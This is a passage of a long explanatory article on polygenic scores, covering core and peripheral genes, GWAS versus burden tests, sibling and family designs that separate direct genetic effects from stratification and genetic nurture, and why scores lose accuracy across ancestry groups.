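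Liu and colleagues think this second case is more likely, but their evidence is weak. In blood, the genes whose activity was most strongly correlated had an average genetic correlation of 0.12. But across all pairs of genes, positive and negative correlations were about equally common, and they would largely cancel out unless they lined up with the genes' effects on the trait. In simulations for *Regulatory network topology and the genetic architecture of gene expression*, Aguirre, Spence and colleagues (2026) also found that some arrangements of genes in the network strengthen the effects of distant variants and others weaken them.

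LDL cholesterol, a cause of heart disease, is one of the best-understood cases. Mutations in any of ten genes can cause inherited disorders of LDL levels, and seven of those genes lie in the 57 regions that a GWAS found significant. The GWAS was therefore good at finding genes that act directly on cholesterol. But those regions explain only about 20% of the heritability, compared with about 80% for all the measured variants together.

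### Are there core genes?

In a 2018 critique, the quantitative geneticist Naomi Wray and her colleagues called the existence of core genes an unwarranted assumption and said that researchers should let the data on each disease guide them, according to Quanta Magazine's *Theory Suggests That All Genes Affect Every Complex Trait*. Wray thinks the idea of a small set of identifiable core genes is misleading for most complex diseases, which may result from disturbances at countless places in the genome, combined with the environment. She accepts that some diseases, such as Huntington's, have a core gene. Variants elsewhere in the genome may help explain why patients with the same Huntington's mutation fall ill at different ages.

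Boyle and colleagues had already conceded that genes might fall on a scale from core to peripheral, and that some diseases might have no core genes at all. Liu and colleagues later narrowed the definition, so that a gene is core only if its product affects the trait other than by regulating other genes. Under this definition, once we know the state of all the core genes, the peripheral genes add no information about the trait.

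The new definition is clearer, but it has awkward results. PCSK9 counts as a peripheral gene, even though it is an important drug target for lowering cholesterol, because its protein works by breaking down the LDL receptor, which another gene encodes. The definition also allows for many core genes, and Liu and colleagues suggest that a typical trait has hundreds. Wray's objection is convincing against a short list of core genes, but less so against a list of hundreds.

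More recent work has not settled the matter. *Exploring the omnigenic architecture of selected complex traits* reports that peripheral genes commonly act together on core genes, but it leaves the size of these effects for future research. The disagreement matters little for interpreting a polygenic score, since both sides agree that the contributions are spread over a very large number of genes. If Wray is right, the small effects may not even converge on a limited set of genes.

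### Same score, different variants

Adding up the contributions also discards information about which risk alleles an individual carries. In a score with 1,000 independent markers of equal weight, where each risk allele has a frequency of 10%, the average person carries 200 risk alleles. Two unrelated people with 227 each would both be in roughly the top 2%. Each would carry a risk allele at about 214 markers, but they would share only about 46 of those markers. Two people with average scores would share about 36 out of 190, so having the same high score makes people only slightly more alike. The overlap would be larger if the risk alleles were more common. At a frequency of 50%, two average people would share most of the markers at which they carry a risk allele, because almost everyone carries one at most markers.

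When a disease has several causes, a polygenic score does not show which of them put a person at risk. Liu and colleagues point out that the genes behind coronary artery disease affect cholesterol, blood pressure, inflammation and the repair of arteries. Two people with the same score might be at risk because of different mixtures of these. A doctor deciding what to treat would learn more from measuring their cholesterol and blood pressure.

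### Why the strongest associations can mislead

Ignoring the sum and studying only the strongest associations is risky. *Specificity, length and luck drive gene rankings in association studies* (Spence, Mostafavi and colleagues, 2025) compares GWAS with burden tests for 209 traits. A burden test pools the rare variants that disable a given gene and compares the people who carry them with everyone else. If both methods ranked genes by importance, they should largely agree, but only 26% of the genes that the burden tests identified were in the top GWAS regions.

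For height, the gene NPR2 ranks second in the burden test, and mutations in it are known to cause short stature. Its region ranks 243rd in the GWAS. The region ranked third in the GWAS contains HHIP, a gene that interacts with proteins involved in limb formation. One association there has a p-value of 10⁻¹⁸⁵, yet HHIP and its neighbours show almost no association in the burden test.

A polygenic score reveals little about biology partly because a variant's rank in a GWAS depends on its frequency as well as its effect. An allele with frequency p explains 2p(1 − p) × effect² of the variance. An allele that adds 0.1 cm and has a frequency of 50% explains 0.005 cm² of the variance in height. An allele that adds 0.2 cm but has a frequency of 5% explains only 0.0038 cm², so it ranks lower despite having twice the effect. Natural selection tends to keep variants with large effects rare, and allele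 frequencies also drift by chance.

Spence and colleagues distinguish a gene's importance (the size of its effect on a trait) from its specificity (how concentrated its effects are on that trait). Burden tests rank trait-specific genes higher, because selection keeps variants that disable a gene especially rare when the gene affects many traits. They also rank long genes higher, because long genes have more places where a disabling mutation can occur. A GWAS ranks trait-specific variants higher, including those that alter a widely used gene in only one tissue. Neither method ranks genes by importance, though adding up the heritability from all the variants that act on a gene comes closer.

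### Recovering mechanisms with experiments

In Gladstone Institutes' *Genomic Maps Untangle the Complex Roots of Disease*, Mineto Ota, a geneticist at Gladstone and Stanford, compares the results of association studies to a map with a starting point and a destination but no roads. In *Causal modeling of gene effects from regulators to programs to traits*, Ota, Spence and colleagues (2025) combined two kinds of data, both missing from a polygenic score, to find some of those roads.

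The first dataset came from burden tests on about 450,000 people. Each variant in these tests disables a known gene, so the results show which gene is involved and whether losing it raises or lowers the trait. The second came from an earlier Perturb-seq experiment on a line of leukaemia cells that resemble the precursors of red blood cells. Researchers suppressed almost 10,000 genes, one per cell, and measured how the activity of the other genes changed. These changes show which genes regulate which others.

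Ota and colleagues studied the average amount of haemoglobin in a person's red blood cells. They began with HBA1, a gene that encodes part of the haemoglobin molecule. If suppressing another gene lowers the activity of HBA1, people with a disabled copy of that gene should have less haemoglobin per cell. Of the ten genes with the largest effects on the trait, seven had a detectable effect on HBA1, and all seven effects were in the predicted direction.

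They then grouped genes with similar activity patterns into 60 "programmes" and worked out which affected the trait. The resulting model gave the correct direction of effect for 43 of the 59 top genes, significantly better than chance. It also explains why the gene SUPT5H has one of the largest effects. SUPT5H promotes haemoglobin production and inhibits both autophagy, the process by which cells break down their own parts, and one phase of cell division. All three effects raise the amount of haemoglobin per cell. A single weight for SUPT5H could have given the size of the total effect but not these three routes.

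The method depends on having the right cells. The same leukaemia data did little to explain the numbers of other types of blood cell, such as lymphocytes. The experiment also showed that genes that regulate autophagy affected haemoglobin, but genes within the autophagy programme had no effect on average. Ota and colleagues conclude that the activity of the genes within the programme is a proxy for autophagy, not a step on the causal path.

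Moonen and colleagues started from the variants, linked regulatory elements to genes in T cells, and then suppressed 7,664 genes one at a time to see what each affects. Some variants associated with multiple sclerosis lie inside the gene CLEC16A, and geneticists had long been unsure whether these variants act on that gene or on its neighbour DEXI. Silencing three elements that contain such variants changed the activity of DEXI but not of CLEC16A. Suppressing DEXI changed the activity of the gene SSB, which affects 115 others, many involved in transporting amino acids and building proteins.

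This is much closer to a mechanism than a weight in a score is, but the first and last steps remain uncertain. The disease-linked elements contain between five and six variants each on average, and silencing a whole element does not show which variant matters. The experiment also did not measure disease, so the last step, from amino acid transport to multiple sclerosis, is still a conjecture. The network is so dense that Moonen and colleagues, starting from just 89 genes that the elements regulate, could reach 56% of all the genes they tested within two steps. That fits the omnigenic picture of closely connected genes, but it also makes a path from a variant to a plausible gene weak evidence that the path contributes to the disease.

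## Scores that reflect family and environment as well as genes

Experiments that trace a variant to a gene start from the assumption that the variant, or one nearby, does something in the body of the person who carries it. For traits such as educational attainment, much of a score's accuracy comes from elsewhere. A marker can predict a trait in four ways:

- The person's own variants affect the trait, which geneticists call a direct genetic effect.
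- The population contains groups that differ in the frequency of an allele and also, for unrelated reasons, in the trait. This is population stratification.
- Relatives' genes affect the trait through the environment those relatives create. A mother's variants might help her stay in school, for instance, and her education might then help her children with their homework. This is an indirect genetic effect, or genetic nurture when it comes from parents.
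- People tend to have children with partners who resemble them. This assortative mating makes variants that affect the trait correlate with one another even across chromosomes, so each one also predicts the effects of the others.

An ordinary GWAS estimates one weight per marker, and that weight can contain all four.

### Chopsticks and red hair

Hamer and Sirota (2000), in *Beware the chopsticks gene*, warned psychiatric geneticists with the story of an imaginary researcher who asks several hundred students how often they use chopsticks and tests their DNA. One marker accounts for nearly half of the variation in chopstick use, and the same association appears at a second university. Two years later, the marker turns out to lie in an immune-system gene whose alleles happen to differ in frequency between Asian and white students.

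A mixture of two groups can produce such a result. Suppose half the students come from a group in which an allele has a frequency of 80% and 90% of people use chopsticks, and the other half come from a group in which the figures are 20% and 10%. Even if the allele is unrelated to chopstick use within each group, it explains 34% of the variance in chopstick use across the whole sample. Testing the marker on new students at the second university does not expose the mistake, because that university has the same mixture of groups.

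In his 1972 book *Inequality*, the sociologist Christopher Jencks imagined a society that keeps red-haired children out of school. Turkheimer, in a passage quoted in *Heritability*, writes that the variants for red hair "would look like 'IQ genes'" there, and suggests that anyone who finds the example trivial substitute skin colour for red hair.

Both stories have a social explanation. The red-hair variants do affect schooling, through other people's behaviour, but the chopsticks marker does not cause chopstick use.

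*How heritability misleads about race* (Block, 1995) uses earrings as an example. When only women wore earrings, the difference between wearers and non-wearers was due to a difference in chromosomes, XX or XY, so wearing earrings was highly heritable. Its heritability has presumably fallen now that more men wear them, although the chromosomal difference between men and women has not changed.

A genetic effect is called "direct" if it starts with the person's own DNA, even if it then passes through the environment. The term is misleading. Pingault and colleagues point out that all genetic effects are indirect in some sense, since they all pass through intermediate steps. If a variant makes people smoke more and smoking gives them lung cancer, the variant has a direct genetic effect on lung cancer. The effect of red-hair variants in Jencks's society is also direct.

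### What a comparison of siblings removes

Geneticists can separate direct effects from the other three sources by comparing siblings. The procedure for one marker is as follows:

1. Count the copies of the allele that each sibling carries and subtract the family's average. If one sibling has two copies and the other has one, the average is 1.5 and the siblings' deviations are +0.5 and −0.5.
2. Do the same for the trait. If the siblings are 172 and 170 cm tall, their deviations are +1 and −1 cm.
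3. Fit a straight line through the deviations from all the families. Its slope estimates the direct effect of one copy.

This pair alone would suggest an effect of 2 cm per copy, which is far too large, but chance differences between siblings average out over thousands of families.

To see why this works, write each sibling's height as

height = (direct effect × copies) + family + everything else

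The family term covers everything that the siblings share, including their ancestry, their parents' income and their parents' genes. Subtracting one sibling's height from the other's leaves

difference in height = (direct effect × difference in copies) + difference in everything else

The family term cancels when siblings are compared. Chance decides which sibling inherits the extra copy, so on average the siblings with more copies have no advantage in "everything else".

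The comparison also removes most of the effect of assortative mating. A tall father may carry height-raising alleles on chromosomes 2 and 7, but he passes on the two chromosomes independently, so a child who inherits one allele is no more likely to inherit the other. Neighbouring variants are still usually inherited together, so the estimate reflects the effect of a stretch of DNA rather than a single variant.

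Among siblings, the chopsticks association disappears, because children raised in one household usually either all learn to use chopsticks or none do. The red-hair association remains, because a red-haired girl and her dark-haired sister have the same parents and home, but only one of them goes to school. Comparing siblings separates the effects of a person's own genes from those of family background, but it cannot show whether the genes' effects come from biology or from how society treats people.

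One weakness of comparing siblings is that it requires larger samples, because siblings differ less genetically than strangers do. Hamer and Sirota calculated that reliably detecting a variant that explains 5% of the variance in a trait would require genotyping 432 people in sibling pairs, compared with 152 unrelated people.

Sibling comparisons can also mislead because siblings affect each other. Suppose an allele adds 1 unit to the carrier's own trait and 0.3 units to a sibling's, perhaps because one child's enthusiasm for reading encourages the other to read. If only one sibling carries the allele, it makes the two differ by only 0.7 units, so the comparison underestimates the direct effect. *Interpreting polygenic score effects in sibling analysis* (Fletcher, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses simulations and family data to argue that sibling comparisons generally fail to recover direct effects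 for this kind of reason. The size of the error depends on the size of these sibling effects, which *Polygenic prediction of educational attainment within and between families* (Okbay, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes as small for several of the traits studied. Researchers who have DNA from both parents can avoid the problem by including the parents' genotypes in the regression instead.

### Education and height

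Okbay and colleagues, who built the education score from the DNA of three million people, tested it on about 53,000 people who had a sibling's DNA on record and about 3,500 who had both parents' DNA on record. Controlling for the parents' scores reduced the slope between a person's score and years of schooling to 55.6% of its original size. For height, the corresponding slope fell only to 91.0%.

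Howe, Nivard and colleagues (2022), in *Within-sibship genome-wide association analyses decrease bias in estimates of direct genetic effects*, compared siblings in 77,832 families, using markers with strong associations. Their results were similar for education and height:

| Trait | Slope left after controlling for parents' scores (Okbay and colleagues) | Share of R² due to direct effects (Okbay and colleagues) | Drop among siblings (Howe and colleagues) |
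|---|---|---|---|
| Educational attainment | 56% | 31% | 47% |
| Cognitive performance | 82% | 68% | 22% |
| Height | 91% | 83% | 10% |
| Body mass index | 96% | 93% | No clear drop |

The second column of figures is the square of the first. If direct effects supply 0.556 of the education score's slope and other sources supply 0.444, squaring the sum attributes 31% of the score's accuracy to direct effects alone, 20% to other sources alone and 49% to the two in combination. Okbay and colleagues count only the 31% as direct, but the remaining 69% is not all unrelated to direct effects, because it includes the combined part.

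Lin found a similar pattern in a long-running study of British twins. On average, about half of the prediction for cognitive and educational outcomes came from differences between families. *Comparing Within- and Between-Family Polygenic Score Prediction* had earlier reported that scores predicted less well within families than between them, by 48% for IQ, 49% for school exam grades and 12% for height, though the difference for height was not statistically significant.

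The drop seems to be smaller for children's test results in Norway. In *Family genetic designs in MoBa provide insights into health and functioning*, Corfield, Shadrin and colleagues (2026) analysed a Norwegian cohort that includes 44,017 sets of mother, father and child with usable DNA. They tested variants that earlier studies had linked to education against national test scores at age 10. Controlling for the parents' genotypes weakened the associations by 23%, compared with 11% for height. The two results may both be right, because test scores at age 10 are a different trait from years of schooling, which also depend on money, ambition and parents' expectations.

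The Norwegian data also provide good evidence that some of the education score's accuracy comes from direct genetic effects. On average, a child's polygenic score should equal the average of the two parents' scores. Corfield and colleagues found that 3,227 children in the top tenth on the tests had higher polygenic scores for educational attainment than their parents' average. The same was true of height scores in 527 unusually tall children. Family background and ancestry cannot explain this, because they do not affect which alleles a child inherits from a given pair of parents.

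Controlling for parents' scores sometimes strengthens an association. In the Norwegian children, a higher score for educational attainment went with slightly fewer depressive symptoms, and this association doubled once the researchers controlled for the parents' scores. A higher score in the mother went with more symptoms in her child, which had masked part of the association with the child's own score.

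### Alleles that parents did not pass on

A parent does not pass on about half of their alleles to a given child. Kong and colleagues used this in 2018 to look for genetic nurture. *The estimation of environmental and genetic parental influences* describes how they used about 22,000 Icelandic sets of parents and child to divide the parents' alleles into those the child inherited and those the child did not. They then calculated a separate score for educational attainment from each group of alleles.

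The second score contains only parental alleles that the child did not inherit. Like an adoptive parent's genes, these alleles can affect the child only through how the parent behaves. Yet the score predicted the child's education, with an association 30% as strong as that of the child's own score, according to *Intergenerational effects of parental educational attainment on parenting and childhood educational outcomes*.

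Comparing inherited alleles with those the parents did not pass on also gives an estimate of the direct effect. The association for inherited alleles reflects both the direct effect and any other influences that go along with having such parents, while the association for the alleles not passed on reflects only those other influences. Subtracting the second association from the first leaves 70% of the original slope, or 49% of R² after squaring. Okbay and colleagues found a lower share, 31%, with their larger score, but both estimates attribute only part of R² to the direct effect.

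The design does not establish that parents' genes affect their children's education through upbringing, because the alleles that parents do not pass on also carry information about ancestry and mating. If educated women tend to marry educated men, the education-linked alleles that a mother does not pass on predict those that the father does. *Examining the role of common variants in rare neurodevelopmental conditions* reports that researchers have attributed 30–45% of the association between scores and educational outcomes to genetic nurture, and that others dispute these figures for this reason. Corfield and colleagues likewise warn that so-called indirect effects have many sources.

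### Nurture, ancestry or mating?

The largest recent attempt to separate these sources suggests that ancestry is the main one. *Family-GWAS reveals effects of environment and mating on genetic associations* (Tan, Jayashankar and colleagues, 2025) combined family data from 17 cohorts to estimate the direct effect of each marker, then compared these estimates with the weights that an ordinary GWAS would give.

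Their argument depends on the different patterns that stratification and mating should leave. In a simple model, assortative mating inflates every weight by the same proportion:

ordinary weight = direct effect / (1 − r)

Here r is the correlation between the parents' direct genetic components for the trait. If r is 0.1, every weight is about 11% too large. The ordinary weights would still correlate perfectly with the direct effects, because multiplying every number by 1.11 does not affect a correlation. But stratification lowers the correlation, because it makes some weights too high and others too low, whether or not the marker has any direct effect.

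For educational attainment, the correlation between the ordinary weights and direct effects was 0.69. Tan and colleagues estimated that 48% of the variance in the ordinary weights was unrelated to direct effects, compared with 11% for height and 59% for depressive symptoms. The correlation was lower within individual cohorts, at 0.55 for education. This makes sense if each cohort has its own accidental mixture of ancestries and the resulting errors partly cancel when researchers combine the cohorts. A statistical correction for stratification also brought most of the correlations close to 1.

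All of this remained after the usual adjustment for ancestry, which uses the main patterns of genetic similarity in a sample and can miss more recent or local ones. Stratification now looks like a routine problem for scores, though in 2000 Hamer and Sirota wrote that there were surprisingly few proven examples of it, if any.

Howe and colleagues had leaned towards mating or genetic nurture instead, because the drop among siblings was about the same for all the markers they examined. The difference in which markers each team studied helps reconcile the two results. Howe and colleagues examined only markers with strong associations, most of which probably reflect real direct effects nearby in the genome. Tan and colleagues examined markers across the whole genome, where most direct effects are tiny or zero and even a small error can exceed them. A score made from a million weak markers will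 include far more of these errors than one made from a few hundred strong markers. Tan and colleagues stress that their results do not make the strong associations false.

Assortative mating still plays a part, especially for education. Among 2,465 couples, Okbay and colleagues found a correlation of 0.43 between partners' years of schooling and 0.175 between their scores for educational attainment. If people matched only on schooling, we could predict the correlation between partners' scores by multiplying 0.43 by each partner's correlation between score and schooling. That correlation is about 0.36 for a score that explains 13% of the variance in schooling, so the prediction is 0.43 × 0.36 × 0.36, or about 0.06. The actual figure is about three times as high, so couples must also match on other things that the score predicts. Differences in ancestry and matching on cognitive performance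 explain part of the excess, and Okbay and colleagues speculate that where people live when they meet explains some of the rest. For height, the correlation between partners' scores was close to the prediction.

Mating patterns can also make two traits appear to share biology. If educated people tend to marry slim people, their children inherit variants for both traits, and the two sets of variants become correlated. In ordinary GWAS data, Tan and colleagues found a genetic correlation of −0.29 between educational attainment and body mass index. When they used only direct effects, the correlation was −0.07, too small to distinguish from zero. Across pairs of traits, the ordinary and direct estimates of genetic correlation tended to differ more when the traits were more strongly correlated between partners.

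### Natural selection and the height of Europeans

Northern Europeans are taller on average than southern Europeans. For about a decade, many geneticists believed that natural selection had contributed to this difference, because polygenic scores for height were higher in the north. In 2019, teams led by Jeremy Berg and Mashaal Sohail showed that the evidence was unreliable. According to *How population stratification led to a decade of sensationally false genetic findings*, stratification explained all or nearly all of that evidence.

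The error was circular. Random drift makes some alleles slightly more common in the north. Northerners are also taller, whether because of diet, genes or anything else. If a GWAS corrects imperfectly for ancestry, it will give those alleles slightly too much weight for height. A score built from these weights will then be higher in northerners, which seems to confirm that they have more alleles for tallness.

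Rosenberg, Edge and colleagues (2018), in *Interpreting polygenic scores, polygenic adaptation, and human phenotypic differences*, warned that small biases of this kind can accumulate over many markers. Suppose 10,000 alleles are each one percentage point more common in the north than in the south, so that the average northerner carries 0.02 more copies of each. If stratification adds 0.01 cm to each weight, the bias alone raises the predicted height of northerners relative to southerners by 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 2 cm. No single weight would look suspicious. The same alleles would also predict height in another sample of Europeans, because that sample would have the same north–south pattern.

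Some evidence for selection on height has held up in a better test, which uses GWAS results from siblings. Howe and colleagues checked whether alleles associated with greater height also show signs of having spread through natural selection over the past 2,000 years. The correlation was 0.022 with ordinary GWAS results and 0.012 (95% confidence interval 0.003 to 0.020) with the sibling results. Selection may well have favoured taller people a little, but this doesn't show whether it explains the difference between north and south.

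### Accuracy within one ancestry group

A score's accuracy also varies among people of similar ancestry. Okbay and colleagues tested their education score on two groups of Americans of European ancestry. It explained 15.8% of the variance in schooling in a study that had followed adolescents into adulthood, but 12.0% in a study of people over 50. In the younger group, 71% of people in the top tenth of scores had a college degree, compared with 53% in the older group. In both groups, about 7% of people in the bottom tenth had a degree.

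Lin followed the same twins from age 7 to 26 and found that polygenic scores predicted their cognitive and educational outcomes better as they got older. The balance between differences across families and differences within them stayed about the same, so both contributed to the improvement.

R² can differ between two groups even if every variant has the same effect in both, because it is the share of total variance that the score accounts for. Suppose a score accounts for 10 units of variance out of 100 in one group, an R² of 10%. In another group, people's environments differ more and the total is 125 units. The score still accounts for 10 units, but R² falls to 8%. The same applies to groups divided in any other way, such as by sex or income. Selecting people by the outcome can instead reduce the total variance. Okbay and colleagues did not use a study of Wisconsin high-school graduates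 to measure how well their score predicts schooling, because the range of schooling among the graduates was too narrow.

These differences mean that a score has no single accuracy, even within one ancestry. They also complicate the idea that a score measures a fixed potential. If a score predicts schooling better in one generation than in the next, changes in schools, families or society have altered how strongly the score relates to schooling, or how much other factors matter.

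### Are scores useful for social science?

The sociologist Burt (2023) argues in *Challenging the utility of polygenic scores for social science* that scores have little to offer research on behaviour such as staying in school. Burt was responding to researchers who say social scientists have a duty to take genetics into account. Harden, for example, has written that ignoring genetics is wrong "in the way that robbing banks is wrong".

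Burt argues that polygenic scores include environmental influences that look genetic. Some enter through stratification and family background, and others through what Burt calls downward causation, in which society treats people differently because of characteristics they inherited, as with the red-haired children. A researcher who adds a score to a statistical model to "control for genes" may therefore remove part of the effect of poverty or discrimination and report it as genetic. Burt considers the problem inevitable for complex social behaviour and does not expect better methods to solve it.

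Family studies partly address this by measuring how much family background and ancestry contribute. They also show that direct genetic effects on education are not zero. The contribution of family background and ancestry varies between social traits. *Genetic associations with educational fields* examined which subjects people study, and found no significant difference between direct effects and ordinary associations in 17,705 people after controlling for their parents' scores. But these scores were very weak predictors, explaining at most about half a percent of the variation.

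Researchers can also build scores from direct effects alone, but these scores predict less accurately. Tan and colleagues made two education scores from the same family data. The score with ordinary weights explained 5.3% of the variance in a British cohort, and the score with direct effects explained 1.8%. The direct-effect score lost much less of its accuracy within families. Part of the gap between the two scores' overall accuracy exists because family-based estimates are less precise, and larger samples would make them more precise.

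Downward causation is harder to deal with because comparing siblings cannot remove it. Burt counts discrimination against people with certain variants as an environmental influence, while Woodward and Kendler count the variants as causes whose effect depends on the discrimination. This disagreement is partly about words, since both descriptions fit the same facts.

Lin defends ordinary scores on different grounds. Much like Plomin and von Stumm, Lin argues that a score predicts better when it picks up advantages that families share, because those advantages affect people's lives. Lin accepts that explaining how a trait develops requires separating the two kinds of effect, as does choosing between embryos, because embryos from the same parents share a family. This is a reasonable defence of scores as predictors, but it does not help the researchers whom Burt criticises, who use scores to measure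 genetic influence. For that purpose, it matters a great deal that around half of the education score's slope comes from something else.

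## Why polygenic scores lose accuracy across ancestries

Even a score that reflected only direct genetic effects would predict better for some people than for others. Most GWAS participants have European ancestry, and scores built from their data usually predict less accurately in people of other ancestries, especially African ancestry. Differences in linkage disequilibrium (LD) can reduce accuracy even when every variant has the same effect in everyone.

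Researchers usually assign people to ancestry groups by comparing their DNA with reference samples from different parts of the world. These groups are not races. Kaplan and Fullerton (2022), in *Polygenic risk, population structure and ongoing difficulties with race in human genetics*, warn that researchers group people by genetic ancestry in GWAS, whereas doctors usually apply risk estimates by self-identified race or ethnicity. They also said it was an open question why scores transfer poorly between ancestry groups. The reason is now fairly clear for African ancestry but less clear for Asian ancestries.

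### One marker in two populations

Take a score with a single marker, which has no effect itself but correlates with a nearby causal variant. If r is that correlation, then

variance the marker explains = r² × variance the causal variant contributes

This follows from writing the trait as b × (copies of the causal allele) + everything else, where b is the effect of one copy. If the marker is unrelated to everything else, its correlation with the trait is r times the causal variant's correlation with the trait. Squaring that correlation gives the formula. The causal variant contributes the usual 2p(1 − p) × b² to the trait's variance, where p is the frequency of the causal allele.

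Suppose the correlation is 0.9 in the source population and 0.5 in the target, and the causal allele's frequency is 0.4 in the source and 0.1 in the target. The effect b and the trait's total variance are the same in both.

| | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Squared correlation | 0.9² = 0.81 | 0.5² = 0.25 |
| Variance from the causal variant | 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 × b² = 0.48b² | 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 × b² = 0.18b² |
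| Variance the marker explains | 0.389b² | 0.045b² |

The marker's relative accuracy is 0.045 / 0.389, or about 12%, even though the causal variant has the same effect in both populations. The weaker correlation alone would have reduced it to 31%, and the lower frequency alone to 38%.

Populations often differ in both LD and allele frequency. Their patterns of LD differ because they have different histories. The variants a GWAS detects differ in frequency partly because of how a GWAS works. Martin, Kanai and colleagues (2019), in *Current clinical use of polygenic scores will risk exacerbating health disparities*, point out that a GWAS most easily detects variants that are common in the population it studies, and these tend to be rarer elsewhere. It also misses variants that are common only elsewhere. Saunders, Vrieze and Liu (2026), in *Insights into the Cross-Population Transferability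 of Polygenic Scores for Substance Use*, describe a variant in the gene ALDH2 that has a large effect on how people metabolise alcohol. It is common in people of East Asian ancestry but extremely rare in everyone else, so a European GWAS of drinking cannot give it a useful weight.

### When the correlation reverses

The correlation between a marker and a causal variant can even change sign between populations. Suppose chromosomes with a certain marker allele usually carry the causal allele in the source population but usually lack it in the target population, where the correlation is −0.5. The score gives the marker allele a positive weight, so people in the target who carry it get higher scores, even though they tend to have less of the trait.

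R² doesn't show this mistake, because −0.5 and 0.5 both square to 0.25, so the relative accuracy is still 12%. But in a score with several markers, a reversed marker cancels out some of the others. For example, suppose two independent markers have equal weights, and their causal variants are equally common and have equal effects. If the markers' correlations with those variants in the target population are 0.5 and −0.5, their contributions cancel and the score predicts nothing.

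A weight can also have the right sign but the wrong size. Aw, Mandla and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden structure in polygenic scores and the challenge of disentangling ancestry interactions*, give a formula for the weight that a marker should have in a given population:

weight = b × r × √(variance of causal allele counts / variance of marker allele counts)

If the marker allele in the first example is as common as the causal allele in the source, its weight there is 0.9b. If its frequency in the target is 0.3, the right weight there is 0.5 × √(0.18 / 0.42) × b, or 0.33b. The source weight is almost three times that. This does not affect R² either, since rescaling a score leaves R² unchanged. But using the source weight to predict people's heights in centimetres would give larger squared errors, on average, than guessing the target population's average height for everyone.

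### A formula for many markers

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical and empirical quantification of the accuracy of polygenic scores*, derived an approximate formula for the relative accuracy of a whole score. With 1 for the source and 2 for the target, it is

R₂² / R₁² ≈ (ρ² × h₂² / h₁²) × (S₁₂ / S₁₁)² × (V₁ / V₂)

where

S₁₂ = Σₖ [ √( pₖ₂(1 − pₖ₂) / (pₖ₁(1 − pₖ₁)) ) × Σⱼ rⱼₖ₁ rⱼₖ₂ ]

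S₁₁ = Σₖ Σⱼ rⱼₖ₁²

The sums run over every marker k in the score and every causal variant j. The terms mean the following:

- ρ is the correlation between the causal effects in the two populations. If the effects are the same, ρ is 1. If ρ is 0.8, the score keeps at most 64% of its accuracy, other things being equal.
- h₁² and h₂² are the heritabilities of the trait. If genetic differences account for less of the variation in the target, even a perfect score will explain less there.
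- rⱼₖ₁ and rⱼₖ₂ are the correlations between marker k and causal variant j in the source and the target. S₁₂ multiplies them together, so a marker with a reversed correlation makes a negative contribution.
- pₖ₁ and pₖ₂ are the frequencies of marker k. The square root adjusts for how much people in each population differ in their number of copies.
- V₁ and V₂ are the variances of the score. If the score varies more in the target without following the trait any better, the extra variation is noise and accuracy falls.

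With a single marker, the marker's frequency cancels out and the formula reduces to ρ² × (h₂² / h₁²) × (r₂ / r₁)². If the causal variant in the earlier example is the trait's only causal variant, h₂² / h₁² is 0.18 / 0.48, and the result is again 12%.

When a score uses many markers, accuracy can fall by more than the share of markers that stop predicting. If two markers are equally good in the source, but in the target one works as well as before and the other has lost all correlation with its causal variant, then S₁₂ is half of S₁₁, and squaring gives a relative accuracy of 25% rather than 50%. Accuracy falls below 50% because the useless marker still adds variation to people's scores, which obscures the signal from the good marker.

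Most of the causal variants are unknown, so Wang and colleagues had to approximate, using only markers that passed the usual significance threshold. For each marker, they treated every SNP within 100,000 base pairs that had an r² above 0.45 with it as a possible cause, and averaged over these candidates.

The researchers tested the formula on simulated traits, using real DNA from UK Biobank, a health study of about 500,000 people in Britain. Although the simulated causal variants had the same effects in everyone, scores based on participants of European ancestry kept an average of 91% of their accuracy in South Asian ancestry, 77% in East Asian ancestry and 46% in African ancestry. When the researchers treated the markers as if they were the causal variants, which leaves only differences in frequency between ancestries, the formula predicted about twice the actual accuracy in African ancestry,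 so differences in LD caused more of the loss than differences in frequency did.

For eight real traits and diseases, the average relative accuracy was 72% in South Asian, 64% in East Asian and 24% in African ancestry. Differences in variant frequency can also raise a score's accuracy, as they did for LDL cholesterol. One variant with an unusually large effect on LDL has a frequency of 3% in European reference samples and 16% in African ones, so with equal effects it contributes more than four times as much variance in African ancestry. The LDL score had a relative accuracy of 40% in African ancestry, but only 16% without that variant.

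### How much accuracy scores lose

Martin and colleagues had measured the loss a year earlier for 17 physical traits in UK Biobank. In their manuscript, accuracy was 4.9 times lower in African ancestry and 2.5 times lower in East Asian ancestry than in European ancestry. The Broad Institute's *Study highlights need to increase diversity within genetic data sets* gives the published figures as 4.5 and 2 times. At the time, about 79% of GWAS participants were of European descent, compared with 16% of the world's population.

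When GWAS of British and Japanese participants were equal in size, each generally gave better predictions for people from its own population. This is good evidence that the loss of accuracy comes from a mismatch between the source and target populations, and that European DNA is not inherently easier to predict from.

In *Dissecting the Predictive Accuracy of Polygenic Indexes for Behavioral Phenotypes*, Alemu, Young and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to 54 traits, including education, well-being and smoking. They took weights for about 2.9 million SNPs from GWAS of people with European ancestry, leaving out anyone they planned to test. They scored participants in UK Biobank and in the Health and Retirement Study, a survey of Americans over 50. In the main text, the average relative accuracy in UK Biobank is 28% for African, 31% for East Asian and 54% for South Asian ancestry.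 The abstract gives 24%, 37% and 51%. In the American survey, the average relative accuracy was 23% for African ancestry, and there were too few Asian participants to analyse.

In UK Biobank, scores for cognition and education lost the most accuracy across ancestries. In people of African ancestry, they kept 12% of their accuracy, compared with 36% for blood biomarkers such as cholesterol. In people of East Asian ancestry, the figures were 15% and 62%. Alemu and colleagues suggest that behavioural traits are more sensitive to culture and economic circumstances. Confounding probably contributes too, because the patterns of ancestry and family background that make the education score more accurate in people of European descent may not exist in other groups.

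Some of the averages are very uncertain. Psychiatric scores appeared to keep 88% of their accuracy in people of African ancestry in UK Biobank, but only 8% in the American survey. The confidence interval for the 88% figure runs from below zero to 192%.

Alemu and colleagues also tested scores with weights from family-based GWAS, which remove most confounding. For body mass index in people of African ancestry, the standard score had a relative accuracy of 0.05 and the family-based score had 0.34. They infer that confounding specific to European-ancestry samples causes part of the loss of accuracy.

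It is surprising for confounding to matter so much for body mass index, because controlling for parents' scores barely weakened that trait's score in people of European ancestry. Body mass index was also the only one of 24 traits for which the improvement survived correction for multiple testing. For 19 of the 24, the family-based scores' accuracy in people of African ancestry was indistinguishable from zero. Another team found no such improvement for body mass index in two American datasets, so the result needs replication.

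### How much LD and frequency explain

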